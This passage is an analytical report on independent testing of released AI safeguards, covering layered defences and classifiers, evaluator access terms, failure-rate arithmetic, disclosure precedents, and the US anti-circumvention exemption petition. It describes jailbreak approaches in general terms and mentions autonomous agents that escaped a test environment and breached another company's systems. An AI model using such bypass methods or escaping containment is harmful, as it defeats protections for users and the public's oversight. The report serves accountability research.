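# Outside research as a check on released AI safeguards

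## What outside research on released safeguards is

A safeguard is any measure that stops a released AI system from giving harmful help or content. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, add safeguards so that a user who asks for help with a weapon or a computer break-in does not get it. Outside research is the testing of those safeguards by people the developer does not employ, pay or direct, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and hobbyists. Some report their findings privately to the company, and some publish them. The hope is that a developer whose safeguards fail in public will build better ones. It is hard to establish whether this happens, partly because outsiders can see so little of the safeguards they test.

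### The layers of a safeguard

A chatbot's refusal can come from the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests, or from other safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence but one that cannot yet prevent all misuse. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that flag unsafe requests or answers, which the paper describes as standard for frontier models (the most capable ones). Developers also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists system prompts alongside safety training and input and output filters.

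OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a fuller list of safeguards. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and tests. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models run with activation classifiers, which read the model's internal computations as it writes and can stop an answer midway. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time, or searches across many conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. OpenAI also acts against individual accounts and reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for users it trusts. It described similar safeguards for its later GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers, then offline detection and disruption of threats.

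The argument for layering safeguards is that each layer has different holes. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates this with stacked slices of Swiss cheese. The comparison slightly overstates the protection, because layering works only if the holes don't line up, and a disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past a classifier too. The layers also differ between products. OpenAI checks speech in its voice models during the conversation and can interrupt with a spoken safety message.

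Outsiders can see almost none of these layers. They send a request and get back an answer, a refusal, an error message or, after enough attempts, a closed account. Usually nothing indicates which layer produced the result. If the same request fails next month, the developer may have retrained the model, tightened a filter or edited the system prompt. The developer can switch layers off and measure them one at a time. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The scores on its card come from the model without the full set of production safeguards, so an outsider's result for the same model can differ from the official one without either being wrong.

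### Who does the testing

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) sorts evaluations by their distance from the company: in-house, under contract, and by people with no contractual relationship to the developer. It allows for grey areas, of which there are many. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) put the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in the middle group. "Admitted evaluator" is a better name for that group, because its members all have the developer's permission to test on agreed terms, and several of them take no money.

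In-house testers have the deepest access and work for the people who can fix what they find, but their employer decides what the public learns. There are also few of them. Longpre estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in many languages that probably nobody on the internal team speaks fluently.

Evaluators admitted by a developer accept limits on what they can disclose in exchange for access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators models with fewer safeguards, and others the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and they class results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay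 evaluators regardless of their results, and some decline.

A year later, Transluce, a nonprofit lab, obtained better terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the November 2026 agreement, which gives Transluce six weeks on site with privileged access to a few models, no payment, and editorial control over its own report. OpenAI still approves the staff, rules on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may tell the public when the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its own team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more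 restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence.

A company can also withhold permission. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. Permission can also be narrow, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging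 Face, another AI company. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Outside researchers need little more than an account, and they choose what to test, how to test it and when to publish. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that thousands of outsiders are willing to test, a scale no internal team can match, that their diversity exposes blind spots, and that they are free of commercial ties to the developer. Most outside assessment uses only the access any member of the public has, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found the same of most third-party work, even counting evaluators whom developers have admitted.

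Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, number of queries and access to the target model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate a gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. But internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The share of requests on which a safeguard fails is also an average over answers, so the first result suggests that outsiders can measure it reasonably well, though the small classifiers in that experiment are very different from a commercial chatbot. The second result suggests that outsiders are badly placed to notice a company treating suspected testers differently from everyone else.

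An organisation can hold different roles in different pieces of work. METR, a group that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, was an outsider when it reported on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 and an admitted evaluator when it reported on GPT-5 that August. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each report by role, and discloses that METR accepts access and usage credit from companies but refuses payment.

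### What a tester finds

A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. A vulnerability is a kind of flaw that an attacker can exploit to breach a system's security, such as an opening for injected code. If a chatbot gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice, that is a flaw but not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and no breach. In April 2025 Longpre observed that people who found ordinary software vulnerabilities could often count on legal protection, reporting platforms and rewards, while people who found other flaws in AI systems had almost none of these.

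Outside research on released safeguards mostly finds hazards, which are harms that could happen, rather than incidents, which are harms that have happened. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers a model that can hack well-protected systems and whose release had not yet led to any reported harm. On those facts, the release is a hazard, and a break-in carried out with the model would be an incident. The purpose of outside research is to find problems before anyone is hurt, although its findings are easy to dismiss when nobody has been.

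### Measuring a failure rate

The failure rate is the share of test requests on which a safeguard fails, under stated conditions. The conditions can move the number enormously.

A model's failure rate depends on which requests are tested. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, produced disallowed output 5.2% of the time on a set of difficult prompts about sexual content. On the same card, OpenAI forecasts a rate of 0.07% for sexual content in everyday use, more than seventy times lower. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly. For the forecast, it took real conversations with the previous model and had the new one rewrite the last reply. Both figures are legitimate, but outsiders rarely have a sample of real traffic, so their failure rates are nearly always rates on hard prompts. It is a mistake for a headline to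 present such a rate as "the chatbot fails 5% of the time".

Someone then has to judge the answers and decide, for example, whether a refusal followed by a useful hint counts as a failure. For disallowed content, OpenAI checks whether the output breaks its policy. For jailbreaks, it scores whether the response meaningfully facilitates harm, so the same answer could fail the first test and pass the second. Software often does the grading, and its false alarms can outnumber real failures when those are rare. If 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms alongside the 10 real cases. OpenAI also warns that readers should not generally compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Such comparisons would otherwise be the easiest way to tell whether safeguards have improved.

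The number of tries matters as much. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent tries, the chance that it holds 50 times in a row is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. After 69 tries the odds pass one half, and after 500 they exceed 99%. A person who wants one harmful answer needs only one failure, so a rate that protects a casual user well may barely slow a patient one.

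The 39% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the safeguard instead always fails on 1% of wordings and never on the rest, repeating one randomly chosen wording 50 times has only a 1% chance of success, while trying 50 different wordings has a 39% chance again. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which raises their chances. If the developer closes the account after ten tries, the 39% falls to about 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

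By the same arithmetic, testers need many requests to measure low failure rates. Fifty tries without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean tries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 4,700 requests before the change and as many after it, which is too many to type by hand.

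The API, the interface through which software calls a model directly, appeals to researchers because it makes thousands of requests practical. But the consumer product may have protections that the API lacks. ChatGPT, for example, applies extra restrictions for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18. A developer can therefore answer an API finding by pointing to the product, and campaign groups and journalists who test chatbots have to take that reply into account. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI argues that the tools and control software around a model change its performance, and that a useful report specifies the claim it tests and the setup. This advice is correct, though it is also convenient for a company under examination.

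A low failure rate can also mean that a safeguard refuses too many harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything never lets harm through. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that they can get in the way of legitimate users. A safeguard is better only if it lets through less harm without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests, so a test should count both.

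### From access to retest

The argument that outside research holds developers to account depends on six successive steps: access, finding, report, publication, response and retest. If one step fails, the later ones can accomplish little.

Access means researchers can use the system and keep their accounts after probing it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers risk bans or even legal action. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor protects them from lawsuits and prosecution, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor in March 2024.

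A finding has to be reproducible by others. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for recording the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and how often the bad output appears.

The report must then reach someone who can fix the flaw. In Longpre's account, people who find flaws tend to stay silent, email a single company, or post on social media before someone else publishes the finding. Emailing one company may not be enough, because jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others, and there are almost no shared channels for reporting them. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but only those within the scope the company sets.

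Publication tells everyone else that a safeguard needs fixing, but too much detail gives the method to people who want to misuse it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. The prospect of publication also gives the developer some reason to take a private report seriously.

A developer's response counts only if it repairs the underlying weakness. A filter that blocks only the prompts printed in a paper would pass a retest that reuses those prompts, so a good retest adds new requests of the same kind. OpenAI states that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. OpenAI is then judging its own fixes, and an outsider who wants to check them must still have access after an embarrassing result is published.

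Even a clean retest shows only that something changed, not why. A flaw that disappeared between versions may have done so for reasons unrelated to any paper, such as the developer's own testing. In testing GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Better evidence that a paper led to the change would be a fix within days of publication, an acknowledgement from the developer, or a published flaw that closes while similar unpublished ones stay open.

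A developer can read a researcher's report and do nothing. Customers can make inaction expensive by leaving, but only if they hear about the flaw and have a safer alternative. The press can publicize the flaw. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified public information to push companies to compete on safety, but they accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability or redress.

Regulators need a legal basis to act. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger this requirement, and a researcher's demonstration that hurts nobody seems even further from the definition. Courts generally need a plaintiff with an injury, and such plaintiffs are now bringing a wave of lawsuits over chatbot harms. Published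 research may matter more in court than to a regulator, because it can help establish the date by which a company knew, or should have known, about the flaw.

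## Two earlier fields that measured the effect of disclosure

Researchers in two older fields have tried to separate the effect of publishing a flaw from a company's other reasons to fix it. One group tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and the other measured how quickly software companies patch security holes. Neither studied the safeguards of today's AI models, but both produced figures on what companies did after disclosure, and the gaps in those figures show what to look for in later cases.

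### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini began studying bias in facial-analysis software after a problem with an art installation she was building as a graduate student at MIT. People controlled the installation by moving their heads, but its commercial face-tracking software didn't work reliably for the darker-skinned members of her team. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some didn't detect a face, and those that did consistently got her gender wrong.

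*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two standard sets of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could fail badly on dark skin and still score well. The researchers therefore built their own set of more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. A dermatologist rated skin tone on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of sunburn.

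In May 2017 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++) and IBM. They used the APIs, with the same access as any paying customer. None of the three products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively. For the darkest-skinned women, two of the products were wrong almost 47% of the time, which is close to chance.

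On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The New York Times published the results, with names, on February 9, 2018. Naming several competitors was part of the method, because a company that sees a rival fix its product has a commercial reason to do the same. The audit doesn't perfectly fit the definition of outside research because, although Gebru did the work as a Stanford student, the title page of Buolamwini and Gebru lists her affiliation as Microsoft Research, part of one of the audited companies.

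Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on August 21, 2018. They used the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies in the meantime, and added two companies to the audit, Amazon and a small facial-recognition firm, Kairos. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each product got wrong, leaving out faces it failed to detect.

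| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of receiving the paper. Their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly changed, but they were already close to zero. The two unnamed companies had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies in 2017. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if naming a company makes it improve.

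The difficulty is the two empty cells in the table. To estimate the effect of naming, one compares the change in the named companies with the change in the unnamed ones:

effect = (N₂₀₁₈ − N₂₀₁₇) − (U₂₀₁₈ − U₂₀₁₇)

The named companies' average error fell 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. The unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, had an average error of 26.9% in 2018, but nobody knows what it was in 2017, so they might have been improving quickly from a worse start or not improving at all.

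Even without the missing figures, the named companies probably improved more. For the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, to have improved by the same number of points, their average error in 2017 would have to have been about 49%, which is no better than guessing. The audit may not explain the difference, since Amazon and Kairos may simply have been slower to improve. They were also not a neutral comparison. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, so it had also been under some pressure, and they chose Amazon because police were using its product.

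The dates can be misleading, as IBM's case shows. IBM responded fastest, with a new version 66 days after receiving the paper. But Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months. The work would then have started in mid-2017, about half a year before the researchers contacted IBM. Puri said the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had used it to address Buolamwini's questions. IBM had some incentive to claim that it was already fixing the problem, but 66 days is not long to build a new model around half a million images, so its improvement is weak evidence that the audit worked.

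The evidence on Microsoft is better. Its update came 189 days after the researchers sent their paper, and Microsoft presented it as a response to recent concerns about accuracy across skin tones. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, reported the announcement alongside the audit's figure of 20.8%. This doesn't prove that Microsoft would otherwise have left the product alone, but its stated reason matches the audit's finding.

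The companies' own figures were a poor substitute for an independent retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The main difference was that IBM counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

Gender classification improved, but facial recognition in general was still not fair. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. To diversify its data, IBM also compiled a dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be in it. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism in the United States,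 IBM left the facial-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. By then the audit was only one of many pressures on the companies.

### Patches before and after publication

Software security offers many more cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether vendors (the companies or projects responsible for a piece of software) release patches sooner once a vulnerability is public. The data came from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of vulnerabilities to vendors, and from SecurityFocus, a website that published them, according to an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006).

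Comparing average patch times would be misleading because some vulnerabilities have no patch when the study ends, and others are reported privately but become public before the vendor has finished the patch. Researchers usually handle both problems with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vulnerability still unpatched on a given day will be patched that day. They then test whether that chance rises after disclosure.

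In the 2006 version, disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched faster when a vulnerability was severe or when CERT/CC had handled it. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's better communication with vendors may explain the second effect. If so, publicity helps get a flaw fixed, and so does a report from someone the company already deals with.

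These vulnerabilities were not disclosed at random, so the estimate is less secure than it looks. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that re-analysed the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003, found that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed open longer than private ones. A plausible reason is that people kept the most dangerous ones private and vendors patched the most dangerous ones first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concluded that private vulnerabilities took about 35% longer to patch on average.

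That conclusion appears backwards. In a hazard model, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch and a shorter wait. The post's model has positive coefficients for severity and open-source software, which fits the original finding that vendors patched both sooner. Its average effect of private reporting is also positive, so by the same reading vendors patched private reports faster even after the adjustment. The model is crude and fits the data poorly, and it neither refutes nor supports Arora and colleagues. The size of the effect depends on how well a model accounts for the choice of what to disclose.

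### Fixed deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered vulnerabilities in widely used software, took away most of vendors' control over when flaws are published. Project Zero (2019) recounts in its policy guide that for more than a decade its researchers had reported vulnerabilities privately and let the vendor decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team, which started in 2014, instead gives vendors 90 days, then publishes the technical details whether or not a fix exists.

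The team has since softened the rule. Since February 2015, a vendor that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline can have the extra time. Since 2021, if the fix arrives before the deadline, the team waits 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. Other organisations chose different periods. Sophos, a security company, listed 45 days for US CERT and 120 for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers.

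Vendors usually meet the deadline. Over the team's whole history to July 2025, they fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time, and Willis (2020), writing for the team, gave a figure of 97.7% for 2019. Willis contrasted the 2019 figure with the six months or more that some fixes had taken around 2014, but the size of any improvement is unclear because the team has published no comparable percentage for the years without a deadline.

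The figures also look less dramatic when split by period. Before the 14-day extension existed, the team published 35 of 204 vulnerabilities without a fix, or 17%. Since then it has published 60 of 1,927 without a fix, or 3%. But vendors fixed another 238 during the extra 14 days. If those count as late, vendors missed the original 90-day deadline about 15% of the time, almost as often as before. Some vendors presumably took the extra time just because they had it, so this comparison slightly understates their improvement. It still suggests that the fall from 17% to 3% came mostly from moving the deadline.

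The time to a fix is more informative than the share of deadlines met. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, calculated an average of 67 days for vulnerabilities reported in 2019, 54 days for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Schoen warned that the samples were small, and that a change in what the researchers chose to test could shift the averages as much as a change in vendors' behaviour. With the mix of vendors held at its 2019 level, about two thirds of the fall comes from a miscellaneous group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen thought that this group's improvement might reflect a change in what the team was testing. Apple's average fell from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, which are modest gains that may be due to chance.

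Vendors have not slowed down since. By November 3, 2026, they had closed 57 of the reports on Project Zero's public list for the year, in 48 days on average, not counting reports that were still open. The threat of publication evidently doesn't always produce a fix on time, even at Google, which employs Project Zero's researchers. By the same date, six vulnerabilities had passed their deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and two of those had been open for 231 days. On the 2025 list, three vulnerabilities in one component took about 200 days each to fix.

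A better comparison would be with vulnerabilities that other people reported to the same vendors, in the same years, without a deadline. Schoen acknowledged that Project Zero's reports may get unusually fast treatment because of the deadline and vendors' trust in the team, and urged vendors to publish their own figures. Project Zero also says that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that lacked a deadline. When that happens, part of the speed comes from delaying fixes for bugs other people reported, and total security improves by less than the team's figures suggest. The team also observed that one vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same target over seven years. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, but the team doesn't name the vendor or rule out other reasons for the change.

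Speed can also produce bad fixes. Willis complained in 2020 that vendors too often patched the reported example and ignored its root cause, which let attackers revive their methods with small changes. Willis also worried that the push for speed might make this worse. In response, the team tried out a rule that year that gave vendors the full 90 days before publication, even if they shipped a fix early, partly so that vendors could look for related flaws.

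In July 2025, the team began a trial to address delays that occur after a supplier finishes a fix. A chip maker, for example, can finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to customers. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of each report, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. This also lets outsiders see when the deadline period began and measure how long the fix takes.

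### Whether publication arms attackers

The main objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that criminals can also learn about it. Some vendors have told the team that publishing a flaw after releasing a fix is still harmful if most users haven't installed the fix.

Project Zero replies that one of its reports typically covers a single link in the chain of vulnerabilities an attack requires, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a different first link. It adds that attackers study patches to work out what they fix, so withholding the details after a fix mainly deprives defenders of them. Sometimes attackers have already found the same vulnerability, in which case withholding the details protects nobody. The team reports that attackers reuse vulnerabilities it published before a fix about as often as those it published after one.

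These are reasonable arguments from people with long experience, but the team is judging its own policy and gives no counts of attacks. Its claim that a fix usually arrives soon after a missed deadline fits poorly with the Pixel vulnerabilities that were still open after 231 days. Arora and colleagues timed patches, not attacks, so their estimate doesn't settle the question either. Google has extended the deadline in ten of about 2,100 cases, including an extension of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors. The strongest argument for deadlines is that they rarely have to be enforced. Vendors fix about 97% of the vulnerabilities in time, so attackers seldom learn of an open one from Project Zero, but every vendor knows that they could.

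The reply is weaker for AI, because a working jailbreak can be a complete attack that anyone can copy, and a developer often can't fix it with a single patch. Researchers therefore have reason to publish failure rates and general descriptions but leave out the prompts. The Gender Shades audit suggests this approach can work, since it put pressure on companies with little more than a table of error rates.

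### A test for later cases

To show convincingly that disclosure improved a safeguard, researchers need the same measurement from before and after the disclosure, a comparison system that they did not name, and a record of the other pressures on the developer at the time. Neither field had all of these. The facial-analysis audit had no earlier measurement of its comparison companies, and Project Zero has neither a rate from before its deadlines nor a matched set of reports without them. Arora and colleagues had a comparison group, but people's own decisions about what to publish determined what was in it.

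The first measurement has to come before both the private warning and the publication, since a company can start work as soon as it hears from the researcher. The second has to use the same scoring rules, or a change like IBM's confidence threshold can look like an improvement. It also needs some new test cases.

The comparison system must be measured at both times and is the hardest part to find for AI. Rival developers read the same papers and often have the same flaws, so an unnamed company may quietly fix its product too. That would make disclosure look less effective than it was. Comparing published flaws with similar unpublished ones in the named system avoids this problem, but it means not telling the developer about the unpublished flaws for a while.

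The record of other pressures should cover lawsuits, press coverage, regulators' demands and new models already in development. It matters most when many pressures coincide, as they did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose image safeguards outsiders tested before and after a public scandal. The record should also include what the developer said about its reasons, and when. IBM would look like the audit's quickest success without Puri's brief remark, in a university press release, about eight or nine months of earlier work.

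## The petition to exempt AI research from US anti-circumvention law

The Gender Shades researchers used face-analysis software much as any customer would, but testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to get past them. In the United States, getting past a digital lock on a copyrighted work can be illegal, whatever the reason. In 2023 a petitioner asked the government to exempt some AI research from that rule. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it thought the rule probably didn't apply to such research.

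### What section 1201 prohibits

The rule is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to help copyright owners fight digital piracy. It forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. To circumvent a measure means to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority, for example by decrypting an encrypted film. A measure effectively controls access if it ordinarily requires people to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password system is the standard example.

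The words "avoid" and "bypass" are broad enough that a researcher who phrases a request so that a chatbot's filter misses it might reasonably wonder whether they apply. A copyright owner who sues can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving actual loss. Detecting a fall in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes roughly 9,400 requests. If a court treated every request as an act of circumvention, the minimum award would be $1.88 million.

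The statute has permanent exemptions for a few activities, including encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register also consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The first cycle, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the 2024 cycle produced more than two dozen. One of the 2024 exemptions protects good-faith security research, but only on lawfully acquired devices or with the permission of the system's owner or operator.

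The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendations for that cycle, explains what a petitioner must show. The locked material must include copyrighted works, and the planned use must be likely to be lawful under copyright law. The ban on circumvention must be what prevents that use, and the harm must be more likely than not to occur within the next three years. Speculation, inconvenience and isolated cases aren't enough, and the petitioner doesn't get the benefit of the doubt when the law is unclear.

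Even a successful petition gives researchers only limited protection. A temporary exemption covers the act of circumvention but not the distribution of tools for it, and it doesn't release anyone from contracts or other laws. An AI company could therefore still close the account of a researcher covered by an exemption.

### Who wanted the exemption

The petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases. His supporters soon asked for the exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement, and some wanted it to cover AI systems that don't generate content. The supporters included HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties; OpenPolicy, a policy firm; and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers.

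A group of academics, including Longpre, also joined. They preferred the term "trustworthiness" to "alignment" for the research they wanted to protect, because it was broader and more common. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' memo on their August meeting with the Office, records their support for an exemption "not limited to security or safety".

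That breadth prompted the petition. Supporters worried that the existing exemption for security research wouldn't protect someone who showed that a chatbot discriminates by race, since that doesn't involve breaking into anything. They named three barriers that researchers might have to circumvent: account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and the safeguards themselves. They also argued that researchers were avoiding some work because they feared being sued as well as losing their accounts.

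None of the big chatbot developers opposed the petition under its own name. The opponents were ACT | The App Association, a coalition called Joint Creators II, and the two organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc organisations worried that the exemption would reach disc players, because manufacturers had begun putting AI in them. ACT and Joint Creators II thought that legislators should settle such questions. The most damaging objection was that supporters hadn't identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. Opponents argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't change.

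On April 15, 2024, two days before the public hearing, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, John T. Lynch Jr., wrote to the Office. The Register mentioned the letter in one sentence, which described it and a later letter from Senator Mark Warner as stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis of the ruling went further, describing the letters from the department and members of Congress as calls for specific legal protections for AI research. Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding, co-wrote that analysis. The Justice Department's letter was useful support, but the Register didn't dispute the value of the research, so the letter couldn't help much with the points on which the petition failed.

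### Why the Register refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT, because supporters had offered no example of the law obstructing research on anything else. Researchers who run a downloaded model on their own machines have no account to lose. Narrowing the request also exposed a flaw in the supporters' draft, which covered circumvention only if the system's owner or operator authorised it. The supporters' complaint was that operators wouldn't authorise the research.

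The researchers did fairly well on two of the requirements. The Register accepted that at least some of the software was probably copyrighted, although she wasn't sure that a chatbot's users ever gain access to the model itself, since other programs may sit between them and the model. She also thought the research would probably qualify as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work.

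The petition failed on causation because a company that doesn't want outsiders testing its chatbot could suspend them, limit their requests or change the model without notice even if section 1201 didn't exist. The Register cited the researchers' safe-harbor paper from March 2024, in which they acknowledged that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions.

The Register then considered whether the researchers' methods were circumvention. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid login isn't circumvention, even when the owner hasn't authorised the use. Under that reasoning, a banned researcher who opens a second account is still using a valid login. The Register added that finding this conduct outside the statute didn't mean she approved of it.

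She found that a limit on the speed of requests isn't an access control, because it requires users to slow down but not to supply anything. Waiting longer between requests looks more like obeying the limit than circumventing it. Researchers had also mentioned switching between internet addresses. The evidence on that was thin, but a court had rejected a similar claim about a website that blocked visitors from certain internet providers, because those visitors could still get in through other providers.

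For outside research, the most important question was whether bypassing a model's safeguards counts as circumvention. The Register considered filters, system prompts and refusal training. None of these requires a user to have anything like a key, and all of them let through an almost unlimited variety of ordinary requests. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but on the evidence she had, the system processes it like any other prompt. Adding seemingly random text to a request came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this would qualify. She was similarly sceptical about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on new data, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

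This reasoning protects researchers partly because the safeguards let so much through. The Register pointed to one study in which OpenAI's filters had missed 60% of phishing-related content without any attack. A stronger safeguard might look more like a lock. OpenAI now reserves some capabilities for people it trusts. If users need a special credential to reach them, breaking the credential check could well be circumvention, though obtaining a valid credential under false pretences might not be, at least under section 1201.

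### The evidence of a chilling effect

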